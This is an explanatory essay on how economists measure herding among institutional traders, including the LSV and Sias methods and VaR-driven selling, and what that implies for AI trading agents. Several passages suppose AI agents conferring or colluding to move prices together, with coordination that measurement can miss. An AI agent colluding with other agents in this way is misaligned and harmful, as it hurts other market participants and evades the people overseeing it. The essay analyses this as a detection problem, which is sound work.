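# Herding among institutional traders and what it can say about coordination among AI agents

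## Herding, coordination and classes of intermediaries

In finance, herding means that more traders take the same side of a market than would if each chose independently. Economists have studied it since the early 1990s, mostly among banks, pension funds and mutual funds, and have proposed several quite different explanations. Regulators and computer scientists now apply the idea to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide on actions, such as placing a trade, and then carry them out.

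Suppose that twenty such agents manage money for twenty different clients. Between 10:14 and 10:15 one morning, all twenty sell all their shares in the same airline. An observer with the trading records sees only the twenty sales, which could have several explanations. The airline may have put out a profit warning at 10:13, which every agent picked up. One agent may have sold first, and the other nineteen may have taken its sale as a sign that it knew something. The firms that run the agents may rank them against each other every month and replace the worst performers, which makes holding the shares alone riskier for an agent than making the same mistake as the others. All twenty may run on the same underlying model and so respond to an ambiguous headline in the same way. Or the agents may have an understanding to sell together. Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example,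 the first few sellers may react to the news, and the rest may react to those first sales.

The scene is invented, but its components are real. In September 2026 the US brokerage Robinhood announced agents inside its app that trade for ordinary customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) puts the customer base at roughly 29 million and describes a demonstration in which the user picked one of three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. According to Robinhood (2026), every agent gets the same dozens of market data sources by default. Over 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents they connected themselves, and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day, though not every use was necessarily a trade. Customers approve each trade by hand unless they switch that setting off, which should slow any herding.

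Roberts wonders what would happen if the agents were to "begin to confer with one another, and move en masse" into or out of an asset. Roberts combines two separate things here, since agents can move en masse without conferring. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that professional traders do not expect to hand over to agents soon, and that they point to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

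### Herding, and who herds

Writers use "herding" in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, an investor has to follow other investors. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, say an investor herds if she would have made an investment without knowing what others had decided, but drops it after learning that they decided against it, or the reverse. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, similarly reserve the word for investors who disregard their private information to follow the market.

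*Causes and Consequences of Short-Term Institutional Herding* (Kremer and Nautz, 2012) uses "herding" in the broad sense, for the tendency of institutions to behave similarly, whatever the explanation. The standard statistic, the LSV measure, shows how far the share of traders on one side exceeds what chance would produce. If agents are normally as likely to buy the airline's stock as to sell it, ten sellers out of twenty agents is what chance would predict, while twenty sellers would count as herding.

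The broad sense is better suited to trading records, which show who bought and who sold but not why. Its drawback is that calling something herding then makes no claim about the cause. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticized earlier empirical work for interpreting clustered trades as herd behavior, although a common reaction to a public announcement would produce the same clusters.

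Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so a whole market cannot herd. Economists therefore look at one class of intermediaries at a time, a group of firms of one business type, such as banks or mutual funds, that invest or trade for others or for themselves. Bikhchandani and Sharma add that the group should be fairly homogeneous and not too large, because a group that holds, say, 80 percent of a stock will probably contain many buyers and many sellers. For AI agents, the natural classes are agents that share a model, a developer or a role.

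The way an analyst groups investors into classes can make them appear to herd when none of them has imitated another. Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine a country whose citizens can hold only domestic stocks and bonds, while foreigners can hold both domestic and foreign ones. When interest rates fall in the foreign country, the foreigners move money into the domestic market and buy from the locals. An analyst who classes investors as foreign or domestic would find a herd of foreign buyers and a herd of local sellers, even though each investor may have decided independently.

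### Three ways to end up on the same side

Unintentional herding, also called spurious herding, occurs when members of a group act alike because they react in the same way to the same signals or rules. Bikhchandani and Sharma give the example of a sudden rise in interest rates, which makes stocks less attractive and leads many investors to cut their holdings without needing to know what the others are doing. Kremer and Nautz explain that professionals are prone to this because they have similar educations and qualifications, tend to interpret information in the same way, and often use similar risk measures.

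Economists disagree somewhat about whether unintentional herding is harmless. Bikhchandani and Sharma call it an efficient outcome. Kremer and Nautz object that it may be inefficient if everyone is reacting to something other than the asset's fundamental value. The objection matters more for AI agents, since the common input could equally be a fact about the airline or a quirk of the model.

Informational herding is following others because their actions seem to reveal what they know. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe 100 investors considering an emerging market. Twenty think it is a good investment and eighty do not, so if they pooled their views they would stay out. Instead, they keep their views private and decide one after another, and the first few happen to be optimists. Some pessimists see them invest, change their minds and invest too, which persuades others, until most of the hundred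 have invested. Economists call it an informational cascade when a decision-maker takes the same action whatever her own information suggests.

Reputational herding is following others because being judged against them makes it risky to act differently. A fund manager may hold a popular stock that she privately thinks is overpriced, because her reputation would suffer less if she lost money along with other managers than if she sold and missed a gain that they made.

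Bikhchandani and Sharma also mention a preference for conformity, but most theory concerns the informational and reputational motives. Traders with either of these motives follow others on purpose, and Kremer and Nautz note that the models typically assume reliable information is scarce. Unintentional herding instead requires a public signal that traders trust.

Stronger herding in a more uniform group is not evidence for one of these causes over the other, because Kremer and Nautz conclude from the theory that either cause would produce it. Traders with the same training and risk models will react alike without looking at each other, and they are also the ones their bosses and clients will compare.

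### Why herding is not collusion

Agents coordinate when each chooses its actions taking into account what it expects the others to do. They can do this without communicating. For example, two friends who lose each other in Paris coordinate if both go to the Eiffel Tower because each expects to find the other there. Collusion is coordination that benefits the participants at others' expense, as when the only two petrol stations in a town keep their prices high, each counting on the other to do the same.

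Hansen and Lee distinguish sharply between herding and collusion. Herding, in their narrow sense, is "uncoordinated imitation" that comes from what others' actions reveal or from psychological bias, whereas collusion is strategic and deliberate. The nineteen agents that copied the first seller had no joint plan. Each treated the sale as evidence about the airline, much as it would an earnings report, and would have sold even if the first seller had not known it existed. If the nineteen had instead agreed to sell so that they could drive the price down and buy back cheaply, they would have been colluding, but the records for that one minute could look identical.

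The distinction between herding and coordination is less clear when managers herd to protect their reputations. A manager who stays with the crowd for this reason is already considering what the others will do. If they reason about her in the same way, they are coordinating by the definition above, even though they have not agreed to anything and may well all end up worse off.

Coordination can also happen without clustering. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes two employers whose AI agents screen the same applicants and can each focus on either the CVs or the cover letters. The employers do better if their agents coordinate by focusing on different material, because the agents then make different mistakes. The presence or absence of a cluster therefore does not settle whether there is coordination.

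### What AI agents have in common

Most of an AI agent's behavior comes from its base model, a large neural network that a developer trains once and then runs for many users. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that set the strength of the connections between its nodes, to fit the training data. For a language model, that data is an enormous body of text. The rest of the agent is ordinary software that supplies the model with information and passes on its orders. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of thirty prominent agents, found that most of them rely on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini.

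One reason two agents on the same base model can act differently is that their inputs differ. An input consists of the prompt, which is the agent's instructions ("sell if the position falls by ten percent"), and the context, which is everything else the model receives at that moment, including the client's portfolio, the headlines, and the agent's own earlier steps. Twenty clients with different goals give twenty different inputs, though the headlines may be the same in all of them.

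The other reason is chance. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token according to them. The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of option i is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). A toy agent that can only sell or hold, and whose score for selling is higher by 2, sells 98 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88 percent at 1 and 73 percent at 2.

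If twenty copies of the toy agent receive the same input and each makes its own draw, all twenty sell in about 8 percent of cases at a temperature of 1, about 70 percent at 0.5 and about 0.2 percent at 2. No copy has information about what the others do. A real agent generates a lot of text before it places an order, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

Copies of one model have the same weights, so the same input gives them the same probabilities. Different models have different weights and may respond differently to the same headline. But, as Ballestero and colleagues point out, developers train many of these models on similar data and use many of the same design features. Researchers need to measure how much agreement this produces.

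Researchers call this kind of sameness algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop. Ballestero and colleagues distinguish primary monoculture, the similarity that agents show when they have no reason to match, from strategic monoculture, the similarity that they adjust when they benefit from matching or differing. In the airline example, twenty copies that would have sold in any case show primary monoculture, while agents that sell because they expect the others to sell show strategic monoculture.

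### From Gensler's warning to a question about evidence

Gary Gensler did much to bring the comparison with traders into AI policy. *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, which he wrote with Bailey in 2020 while a professor at MIT, argued that broad adoption of deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, could make the financial system more uniform and more fragile. According to Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance*, they reasoned that models that draw on the same datasets will tend to make highly correlated predictions, which results in "crowding and herding". Gensler and Bailey treated communication between models at different firms as a separate danger, and thought that regulators might recognize it only after the fact.

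By July 2023 Gensler chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. In *“Isaac Newton to AI” Remarks before the National Press Club*, Gensler (2023) warned that AI could promote herding if individual actors made similar decisions because they were "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator". He added that this could encourage monocultures. Such herding would be unintentional, because the actors would neither imitate one another nor agree to act alike. Gensler presented it as a possibility and did not estimate its size.

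Supervisors still share the worry. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) said that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility, though she noted that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. Ballestero and colleagues quote Gensler's warning alongside one from Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who wants companies to ask whether an AI tool "facilitates coordination with competitors". An official who sees only twenty simultaneous sales cannot tell whether they resulted from coordination, which is Glad's concern, or from a shared signal, which is Gensler's.

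Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, specifies how much seeing agents cluster should change the odds that they are coordinating. The odds after the observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of such a cluster if the agents are coordinating and divided by its probability if they are not.

Suppose coordination had a 1 percent chance beforehand, and coordinating agents would all sell together 90 percent of the time. If the alternative is twenty independent agents, each with an even chance of selling, the probability that they would all sell is about one in a million, and seeing them do so raises the odds of coordination to more than 9,000 to one. If the alternative is twenty copies of the toy agent at a temperature of 0.5, they would all sell 70 percent of the time anyway, and the chance of coordination rises only to about 1.3 percent.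 The sales are the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on how often agents of a given class would cluster without coordinating. Economists have spent three decades trying to work that out for human institutions from trading records.

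## How herding is measured in trading records

*The impact of institutional trading on stock prices* (Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) introduced the LSV measure, which most later studies of institutional herding use.

### The LSV measure

For one stock in one quarter, the formula is

H = |B/(B + S) − p| − AF

B is the number of money managers who held more shares of the stock at the end of the quarter than at the start, and S is the number who held fewer. Managers whose holdings did not change are left out, so B/(B + S) is the fraction of the remaining managers who were buyers. Each manager counts once, so the largest in the study, with $12 billion, has the same weight as the smallest.

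The term p is the expected share of buyers if nothing sets this stock apart from the others. Lakonishok and colleagues estimate it by dividing the number of purchases by the total number of purchases and sales across all stocks the managers traded that quarter. It need not be one half, because managers who receive new money to invest will buy more of everything. In the study's data, 51.5 percent of all changes in holdings were purchases, and the share varied from quarter to quarter. The vertical bars in the formula drop the minus sign, so heavy selling counts as much as heavy buying.

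AF, the adjustment factor, allows for chance. If twenty people each toss a coin, the number of heads differs from ten by 1.76 on average, or 0.088 as a fraction of the twenty. Similarly, AF is the average distance between p and the fraction of active managers who buy, assuming that each buys with probability p regardless of what the others do. The binomial distribution gives this average, which shrinks as the number of active managers grows. With p at 0.5, AF is 0.19 for five active managers, 0.088 for twenty and 0.04 for a hundred.

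Suppose twenty managers trade a stock, p is 0.5, and fourteen of them buy. The share of buyers is 0.7, which is 0.2 away from p, so H = 0.2 − 0.088 = 0.112. If exactly ten had bought, H would have been −0.088. When managers choose independently, the negative values cancel the positive ones, and the average over many stocks is zero. A single value of H is weak evidence, since twenty managers choosing by coin toss would split fourteen to six or more unevenly about 12 percent of the time. Researchers therefore average H over thousands of combinations of stock and quarter.

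When twenty agents all sell an airline's shares and p is 0.5, H is 0.412, the highest value it can take for a group of that size. If the agents had instead sold everything they owned that day, no one would have bought anything, so p and AF would be zero, and H would be zero for every stock. The measure detects only clustering in particular stocks beyond the general trend. Lakonishok and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot detect managers who all move into or out of the stock market together.

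### What the pension fund managers did

The data came from SEI, a company that evaluates investment performance, and covered the shares that 769 funds held at the end of each quarter from 1985 to 1989. A total of 341 managers ran the funds, most of which were corporate pension plans. Lakonishok and colleagues expected herding to be easier to find here than in a random sample of institutions, because the managers competed for the same clients and SEI evaluated them all.

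Lakonishok and colleagues found very little herding. The mean of H was 0.027. They explain that if p were one half, 52.7 percent of the active managers in an average stock would be on one side and 47.3 percent on the other. The median was only 0.001. In a separate test, they picked one manager at random for each stock and quarter and used the other managers' trades to predict whether that manager had bought or sold. The others' trades explained less than 1 percent of the variation. They wrote that the low figures surprised them.

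Herding was stronger in the stocks of smaller companies, but those stocks made up a tiny part of the managers' business:

| Size of company (fifths of the market) | Mean H | Share of all changes in holdings | Share of dollar value traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.061 | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| Second | 0.039 | 7.9% | 0.42% |
| Third | 0.028 | 21% | 2.8% |
| Fourth | 0.020 | 34% | 12.7% |
| Largest | 0.016 | 35.7% | 84% |

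Managers might also herd into an industry without choosing the same company, as when one buys IBM and another buys Apple. Lakonishok and colleagues tested this by treating each industry as a single stock, and found an even lower H, 0.013. *Do Mutual Funds Herd in Industries?* (Celiker, Chowdhury and Sonaer, 2015) reports a similar H, between 0.015 and 0.016, for US mutual funds from 1980 to 2013.

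A low average H can hide herds that trade with each other. If all the managers who look for fast-growing companies buy a stock from all the managers who look for cheap ones, the two groups cancel out in the H measure. This did not concern Lakonishok and colleagues, because they wanted to know whether institutions destabilize prices, and managers who sell to one another do not. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether traders are acting together, because the managers within each group could all be making the same trade.

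### Counting whoever makes the decision

Lakonishok and colleagues had data on individual funds, but they counted managers instead because funds under the same manager usually had "similar, if not identical, holdings". Each manager ran between one and seventeen of the funds. If a manager decided to sell a stock from seventeen funds, counting by fund would treat that one decision as seventeen separate pieces of evidence about herding.

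Counting funds instead of managers can make a large difference. For example, a manager with seventeen funds might sell a stock in all of them, while three other managers with one fund each also trade it, two buying and one selling. A count of funds gives eighteen sellers and two buyers. With p at 0.5, H is 0.312, which looks like herding only because one manager's decision is counted seventeen times. A count of managers gives two sellers and two buyers, and H is below zero.

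An institution's legal form does not settle who the decision-maker is. Unlike Lakonishok and colleagues, Celiker and colleagues counted individual mutual funds rather than the companies that own them, because funds in one family can trade with the herd, against it or independently, and a family total would hide this. Both choices follow the rule of counting separately only those who decide separately. This rule is harder to apply to AI agents, since twenty agents that run on one model may be closer to one decision-maker than to twenty.

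Researchers who have only anonymous trading records often assume that any trade above a certain size comes from an institution. In *Herding of Institutional Traders*, Kremer (2010) was able to check how this assumption affects the results, because banks and other financial firms in Germany must report their trades to the country's financial supervisor, whose records name the institution behind each one. Kremer used 167 million trades that 1,120 institutions made on their own account in 130 stocks between July 2006 and March 2009.

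Using the institutions' true identities and calculating H daily, Kremer found a mean of 0.014. She then treated the same records as if they were anonymous. She dropped the small trades (those under €34,000 for the largest companies, with lower limits for the rest) and counted every remaining trade as the work of a different institution. The mean rose to 0.046, more than three times as high. Because she made both changes at once, the comparison does not show how much of the increase comes from counting one institution many times and how much from dropping the small trades.

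The anonymous data also showed a change in the wrong direction. In the thirty largest German stocks, herding among identified institutions fell from 0.044 to 0.032 after the financial crisis began in August 2007. In the anonymous data it rose from 0.025 to 0.057, so a researcher with only that data would have wrongly concluded that the crisis more than doubled herding in those stocks.

### Trades between two reporting dates

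US institutions generally report their holdings once a quarter, so researchers have to infer trades from the difference between two reports. If the twenty agents had sold their airline shares at 10:14 and bought them back a week later, a quarterly report would show no change. Lakonishok and colleagues thought such round trips were rare among pension funds, which was probably true in the 1980s, but acknowledged that their data could not rule out herding over shorter periods.

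Quarterly data can also exaggerate herding. If one bank buys a stock in the first week of January and another buys it in the last week of March, they count as buying together, even though their reasons may be unrelated.

Kremer measured the combined effect of these two errors by aggregating her daily records into quarters. The mean of H for all stocks rose from 0.014 to 0.023, so on balance the quarterly figures overstated daily herding. For the thirty largest stocks, it stayed at about 0.036. The size of the error therefore depends on the stocks, and subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the older quarterly studies.

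In Kremer's daily data, German institutions herded most in the largest companies' stocks and not measurably in the smallest, whereas the American pension fund managers had herded most in the smallest. Kremer attributes the German pattern to shared trading styles and risk models. Both findings could be correct, since the two studies differ in country, decade, type of institution and data frequency, but the contrast means that herding in small stocks is not a general rule among institutions.

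The formula also assumes that every active trader could have bought or sold, with the same probability p for every stock. A fund that may not sell short cannot sell shares it does not own, so it can only buy a stock that is not already in its portfolio. Kremer points out that the assumption fails for most of the mutual funds in earlier studies, though it is reasonable for the German institutions. In a stock that few funds own, the ban on short selling alone could produce a surplus of buyers.

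### Who follows whom from one quarter to the next

The LSV measure treats each period separately, so it cannot show whether some traders moved first and others followed. *Institutional Herding* (Sias, 2004) tests directly whether institutions follow one another over time.

His method begins, like the LSV measure, with the share of active institutions that bought each stock in a quarter. He subtracts the average share across all stocks and divides by the standard deviation, which puts every quarter on the same scale. He then correlates these standardized shares with those of the previous quarter. A correlation of zero means that a stock's popularity last quarter does not help predict its popularity this quarter. A positive correlation means that institutions tend to buy the stocks that institutions bought the quarter before.

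The two measures can give different results. If the share of buyers among each stock's traders stays close to the average, but the small differences persist from one quarter to the next, H will be low and the Sias correlation high. If everyone buys a stock in one quarter and traders are evenly split between buying and selling it in the next, H will be high in the first quarter, but the stock will add little to the correlation.

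A positive correlation could arise without any institution following another, because a large institution may take months to build up a position. Sias therefore splits the correlation into two parts. Let D be 1 for an institution that buys a stock and 0 for one that sells it. For every stock, Sias subtracts each quarter's average D from the institutions' D values for that quarter, then multiplies each institution's result this quarter by each institution's result last quarter. The product is positive if both traded on the same side and negative if they traded on opposite sides. The products that pair an institution with itself add up to the part that comes from institutions following their own trades, and the rest add up to the part that comes from following others.

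Celiker and colleagues say that repeating one's own trade cannot count as herding, and they are right under the definition this literature starts from. An institution that spreads one purchase over two quarters has made one decision. Counting it twice is the same mistake as counting seventeen funds under one manager separately.

Sias applied the method to quarterly data on US institutions from 1983 to 1997. He found that their demand for a stock was positively correlated with their demand for it in the previous quarter, and that they followed both their own trades and each other's. They also chased recent price rises, which could lead them to the same stocks without following each other, but Sias found that this accounted for little of the herding. Last quarter's demand predicted this quarter's demand better than last quarter's returns did. He concluded that the results fit best with informational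 herding, in which institutions infer information from each other's trades.

Later studies using Sias's method differ on how much of the correlation comes from following others. Guo, Holmes and Altanlar (2020), in *Is Herding Spurious or Intentional?*, studied US institutions from 1993 to 2015 and found a correlation of 0.343, more than twice what Sias had found. Of this, 0.276 came from institutions following others and 0.067 from following their own trades. Kremer found a day-to-day correlation of 0.164 for the thirty most active German traders, slightly higher than Sias's. Most of that, 0.114, came from traders following their own trades, and 0.050 came from following others.

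Some of this difference is probably real. A bank that works through a large order over several days will repeat its own trades from one day to the next, but it may have finished long before the next quarter. Group size may also explain some of the difference. Thirty institutions can form at most 30 pairs with themselves and 870 with each other, while 150 institutions can form 150 and 22,350. In a large group, even a slight general tendency to trade like last quarter's buyers can outweigh each institution's strong tendency to repeat its own trades. This makes the share that comes from "following others" hard to compare between groups of different sizes.

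### Following without copying

A fund can also count as "following others" in Sias's calculation without knowing what the others traded. Suppose one fund sells its shares in the airline in March after reading a report on fuel costs, and another reads the same report later and sells in April. The second fund counts as following the first, even if it had no idea that the first had sold.

Guo and colleagues concluded, contrary to Sias, that most of the following in their data was spurious, meaning that institutions traded alike because they responded to the same information rather than because they copied each other. They tested this with changes in stock analysts' recommendations. They reasoned that if institutions mainly respond to shared information, an upgrade or downgrade should make some of them switch sides and join those who had traded that way the quarter before, raising the part of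 herding that comes from following others. The change should lower that part if institutions mainly copy each other, because some would stop copying and act on the new information. The part from following others was 0.250 for stocks with no change in recommendation, 0.299 after upgrades and 0.312 after downgrades.

Their test assumes that copiers pay less attention to others when news arrives. But copiers might instead follow the first institutions to react to an upgrade, and then copying would rise too. The result is therefore evidence against Sias's interpretation, but it is not conclusive. Sias himself later reached a different conclusion about whole industries. *Institutional industry herding* (Choi and Sias, 2009) reports that the correlation between institutional demand for an industry in one quarter and the next averaged 40 percent, and its further tests suggested that correlated signals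 were the main cause.

Researchers can also look for a cause of herding by testing whether institutions follow their own class more than others. In *Stock Splits and Informational-based Herding*, Iannino (2013) divided US institutions into banks, insurance companies, investment companies, independent advisers and a mixed group of others. She correlated each class's demand in one quarter with the previous quarter's demand from the same class, and separately with that from all institutions. She argued that reputational herding should make the first correlation considerably higher than the second, because clients and employers compare managers with their direct peers.

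Institutions of the same class can react alike without copying one another, which is the same difficulty Kremer and Nautz found with uniform groups. A bank that reacts to news a little later than other banks will appear to follow them more closely than it follows insurers. The classes themselves are also uncertain. Iannino had to correct for a 1998 merger of two databases that moved many institutions into the catch-all class.

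Iannino also tried to remove the part of the correlation that common market conditions could explain, such as returns on the whole market or on the shares of small companies. The average correlation fell only from 0.457 to 0.448. Because these are broad market factors, the remaining correlation could still reflect shared news about individual companies, such as a profit warning from one airline that every institution read, rather than deliberate imitation. She notes that the Sias correlation does not show whether imitation is intentional.

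### What it means to reject independence

The LSV measure starts from the assumption, or null hypothesis, that each trader buys with probability p, independently of the rest. If H averages clearly more than zero, that assumption is false and the trades are statistically dependent. With enough data, the test can reject the assumption even when the dependence is very slight. Lakonishok and colleagues had so many observations that all their results were statistically significant, so they did not report standard errors.

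Traders' choices can be statistically dependent even if the traders have no contact with each other. Suppose that in a given quarter half of all stocks have good news and half have bad news. Twenty managers each read the news without seeing what the others do, and each buys with probability 0.7 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad. Across all stocks p is 0.5, but the average H is about 0.114, more than four times the figure for the pension fund managers. The measure correctly detects that the managers' choices are correlated, which happens here because they all read the same news.

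H can also lead a researcher to miss real coordination. If twenty agents agreed that in every stock ten would buy and ten would sell, H would be −0.088 every time. A researcher who looked only for positive values would find no herding, even though the agents were coordinating perfectly. A consistently negative average is a sign that the choices are not independent, because independent traders do not split so evenly on average.

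Lakonishok and colleagues acknowledge that even their clearest positive result, the extra herding in small stocks, fits each of the main explanations. Managers may have herded unintentionally, each selling small stocks that had lost value so that clients wouldn't see an embarrassing portfolio. They may have paid more attention to what others were buying because there is less public information about small companies. Or they may have worried about their reputations, since holding on to IBM when others sell is easier to defend than holding on to an obscure company.

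## Institutions of one class that trade alike without copying

Unintentional herding requires only that many traders receive the same signal and respond to it in the same way. Suppose a rating agency downgrades the airline's bonds to junk, and all twelve pension funds that own the bonds have mandates forbidding junk. Each manager reads the announcement, checks the mandate and sells. Because the mandate would make each fund sell even if no other fund owned the bonds, the sales are no evidence that the funds are coordinating.

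Institutions of one class share more than their mandates and their managers' training. Banks in one country have the same supervisor, which sets how much capital they must hold against their risks. Many institutions read the same analysts. Clients often compare funds with a stock index, so managers have a reason to buy a stock when it joins the index and sell it when it leaves. According to *Portfolio Complexity and Herd Behavior*, Walter and Weber showed in 2006 that changes in the make-up of two German indices accounted for a large part of the herding they detected in German stocks.

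### Value-at-risk as a shared rule

Banks also share a way of limiting risk. Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in a hundred. If daily returns follow a normal distribution with an average near zero, this loss is

VaR = 2.33 × σ × V

where V is the value of the portfolio and σ its volatility, the standard deviation of its daily returns. A bank with €100 million in shares and a daily volatility of 1 percent has a VaR of €2.33 million. Suppose its limit is €2.5 million. If volatility doubles to 2 percent, its VaR rises to €4.66 million, and the bank has to sell about €46 million of its shares to get back under the limit. It has to do this even if it thinks the shares are cheap.

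Other banks that use the same formula and the same price history will reach their limits at about the same time. Their sales push prices down and volatility up, which can push more banks past their limits. Kremer and Nautz cite a 2007 simulation by the International Monetary Fund in which banks with the same risk models sold together in volatile periods. The Fund also found that all the major investment banks used VaR models based on historical data.

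### What thirty active traders did in Germany

Kremer and Nautz looked for this effect in the German supervisory records from 2006 to 2009 that Kremer had used. They concentrated on the thirty most active of the 1,120 institutions, which accounted for 80 percent of the volume. They confirmed from annual reports that the German banks in this group all used VaR models and limits, and they expected the foreign banks to have similar systems.

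The thirty institutions herded more than institutions in general. Their mean daily H was 0.025, which means that about 2.5 more traders in every hundred were on the same side than chance would predict. The mean for all 1,120 institutions was 0.014. For the thirty institutions, H was 0.052 in the thirty largest stocks, 0.012 in mid-sized companies and 0.016 in small ones.

To find the cause, Kremer and Nautz tested how H changed with a stock's volatility over the previous 250 trading days, the minimum period that bank capital rules then required. They reasoned that volatility reflects uncertainty, so if uncertainty makes traders copy each other, higher volatility should increase herding among both buyers and sellers. If VaR limits are the cause, higher volatility should increase herding only among sellers. For comparison, they ran the same test on the 1,090 less active institutions, most of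 which did not have to hold capital against market risk. The table gives the estimated effect of volatility, with standard errors in brackets.

| Group | Herding among sellers | Herding among buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 most active | +0.0020 (0.0012) | −0.0096 (0.0009) |
| 1,090 less active | −0.0007 (0.0016) | −0.0055 (0.0033) |

The active traders sold volatile stocks together more and bought them together less, while the less active institutions showed no increase in joint selling. Kremer and Nautz call the asymmetry a clear indication of unintentional herding and suggest that common risk management may be a reason for it.

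The evidence is much stronger for the second half of this pattern than for the first. Kremer and Nautz mark the increase in selling as significant at the 1 percent level, but the estimate is about 1.7 times its standard error, which would normally be significant only at the 10 percent level. The difference between the two groups is also uncertain, because their selling coefficients are 0.0027 apart and the standard error of that difference is about 0.0020 if the estimates are independent.

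The drop in joint buying is more than ten times its standard error. VaR limits could explain it, since a bank close to its limit has a reason to avoid volatile shares, but so could a general dislike of volatile shares among professional traders. Kremer and Nautz did not observe the banks' limits, so they could not check whether the banks that sold were the ones that had reached theirs.

Their test also misses the most direct effect of a VaR limit. A bank that exceeds its limit may sell some of everything, but H only detects selling that is heavier in some stocks than in others.

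Kremer and Nautz also found that the active traders tended to buy stocks that had fallen the day before and sell stocks that had risen. Momentum traders do the opposite, and the pattern doesn't look like panic selling either. Kremer and Nautz attribute it to shared preferences and investment styles.

After the thirty sold a stock together, its price kept falling for about five days, and the effect disappeared within another week. The same regressions showed no reversal after joint buying. Kremer and Nautz conclude that the selling briefly pushed prices too low, so herding can destabilize prices even when nobody is copying.

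### Does herding in large stocks rule out copying?

Kremer and Nautz's other main argument is that the herding was strongest in large, heavily traded stocks. Copying is most useful to traders who have little information of their own, and they are more likely to be in that position with a small company that few analysts follow. Large companies attract far more coverage, so traders have more signals in common. Herding in large stocks should therefore come mostly from shared signals.

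The LSV measure may produce some of this pattern by itself. Jurkatis shows in *Why you should not use the LSV herding measure* that it underestimates herding by 20 to 100 percent, and that the error varies with the number of active traders. If every trader buys with probability 0.6 in half of all stocks and 0.4 in the other half, the tendency to cluster is the same in every stock, but the average H is 0.015 in stocks with five active traders, 0.024 with ten and 0.036 with twenty-five.

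Large stocks do have more active traders. On an average day, 51 of the 1,120 institutions traded each of the thirty largest German stocks, compared with 11 for the small companies. The error could explain part of the difference in H but probably not all of it, since H among the thirty active traders was more than three times as high in the largest stocks as in the small ones, and it was lower for mid-sized companies than for small ones even though the mid-sized companies had more traders. The error could also help explain why Kremer and Nautz found that H rises with trading volume, because busy days tend to have more active traders. It is less likely to explain the effects of volatility, which went in opposite directions for buyers and sellers.

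British data support the argument less than they first appear to. Lu, Fang and Lee (2017), in *The Informational and Non-Informational Compositions of UK Fund Managers' Dynamic Herding*, applied Sias's method to UK mutual funds from 2002 to 2009. They concluded that managers were more likely to herd in large stocks, because the estimate of how much managers followed each other was statistically significant only there. But the estimate for the smallest stocks was slightly higher, 0.068 against 0.059, and much less precise, so the data do not show a difference between large and small stocks.

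Even a real difference would mainly be evidence against informational herding, because a manager who worries about her reputation has good reason to follow her rivals in the large stocks that most of them own.

The argument from volatility has also weakened since. Boortz, Jurkatis and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of information risk and market stress on institutional herding*, simulated a model in which traders follow others' trades because those trades may reveal information. In this model, market stress increases herding among sellers and reduces it among buyers, the pattern that Kremer and Nautz, who also worked on this paper, had earlier thought incompatible with copying.

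A year later, *Information Risk, Market Stress and Institutional Herding in Financial Markets* (Boortz, Jurkatis and colleagues, 2014) tested the model on intraday German trades. Herding among both buyers and sellers increased with information risk, the chance that the other party to a trade knows more. The model predicts this increase, but a shared risk rule does not. Shared rules and preferences remain a plausible explanation for much of the herding in Germany, but the records do not rule out copying.

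### Evidence from other classes

If members of a class trade alike because they have the same mandates and use the same data, they should follow their own class more than other classes. Lu and colleagues report that UK growth funds, which buy companies they expect to grow quickly, mostly followed other growth funds, but that value funds, which look for cheap shares, mostly followed funds of other types. The researchers suggest that growth funds may have led the other funds.

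The published figures leave it unclear which type of fund mostly followed its own type and which mostly followed others. Under the formula that Lu and colleagues use, the figures for following the same type and following other types should add up to the total for following other funds, which is 0.0675 for growth funds. The two parts printed for growth funds add up to 0.0998, while those printed for value funds add up to 0.0675. If the table has growth funds' figures in the value funds' row, growth funds mostly followed other types, the reverse of the reported finding.

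*Industry Herding by Hedge Funds* (Caglayan, Celiker and Sonaer, 2018) provides clearer evidence of following between classes. Hedge funds herded into and out of industries much less than other institutions did. Hedge funds generally have fewer constraints, so this fits the idea that shared constraints produce herding. But the other institutions tended to follow hedge funds, which neither a common mandate nor a fear of falling behind direct competitors can easily explain. They may have been learning from hedge funds or reacting more slowly to the same information.

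Researchers also disagree about the cause of industry herding. Choi and Sias attributed it mainly to correlated signals among US institutions. *Institutional industry herding: intentional or spurious?* (2013) concludes that Spanish funds herded intentionally in most sectors, because the herding occurred mainly when returns were poor and volatility and trading volume were high. But a shared risk rule would also make funds sell together at such times. Celiker and colleagues found that industry herding by US mutual funds was related to momentum, the tendency of industries that have recently done well to keep doing well. Past returns are public, so funds can react to them without watching each other. The herding did not push industry prices away from fundamental value.

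Guo and colleagues' findings on how institutions responded to analysts are also consistent with a shared signal. After upgrades, the part of herding that came from following other buyers rose from 0.148 to 0.172, and after downgrades, the part that came from following other sellers rose from 0.101 to 0.158. Institutions also repeated their own earlier trades less often after either. Many seem to have changed their plans in the direction the analysts recommended, although some may have copied the first to react.

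### AI agents that read the same sources

The theory of unintentional herding predicts that AI agents with the same news feed will cluster even if they cannot observe each other. They should cluster more when more of their information is the same, and less when the shared source is removed.

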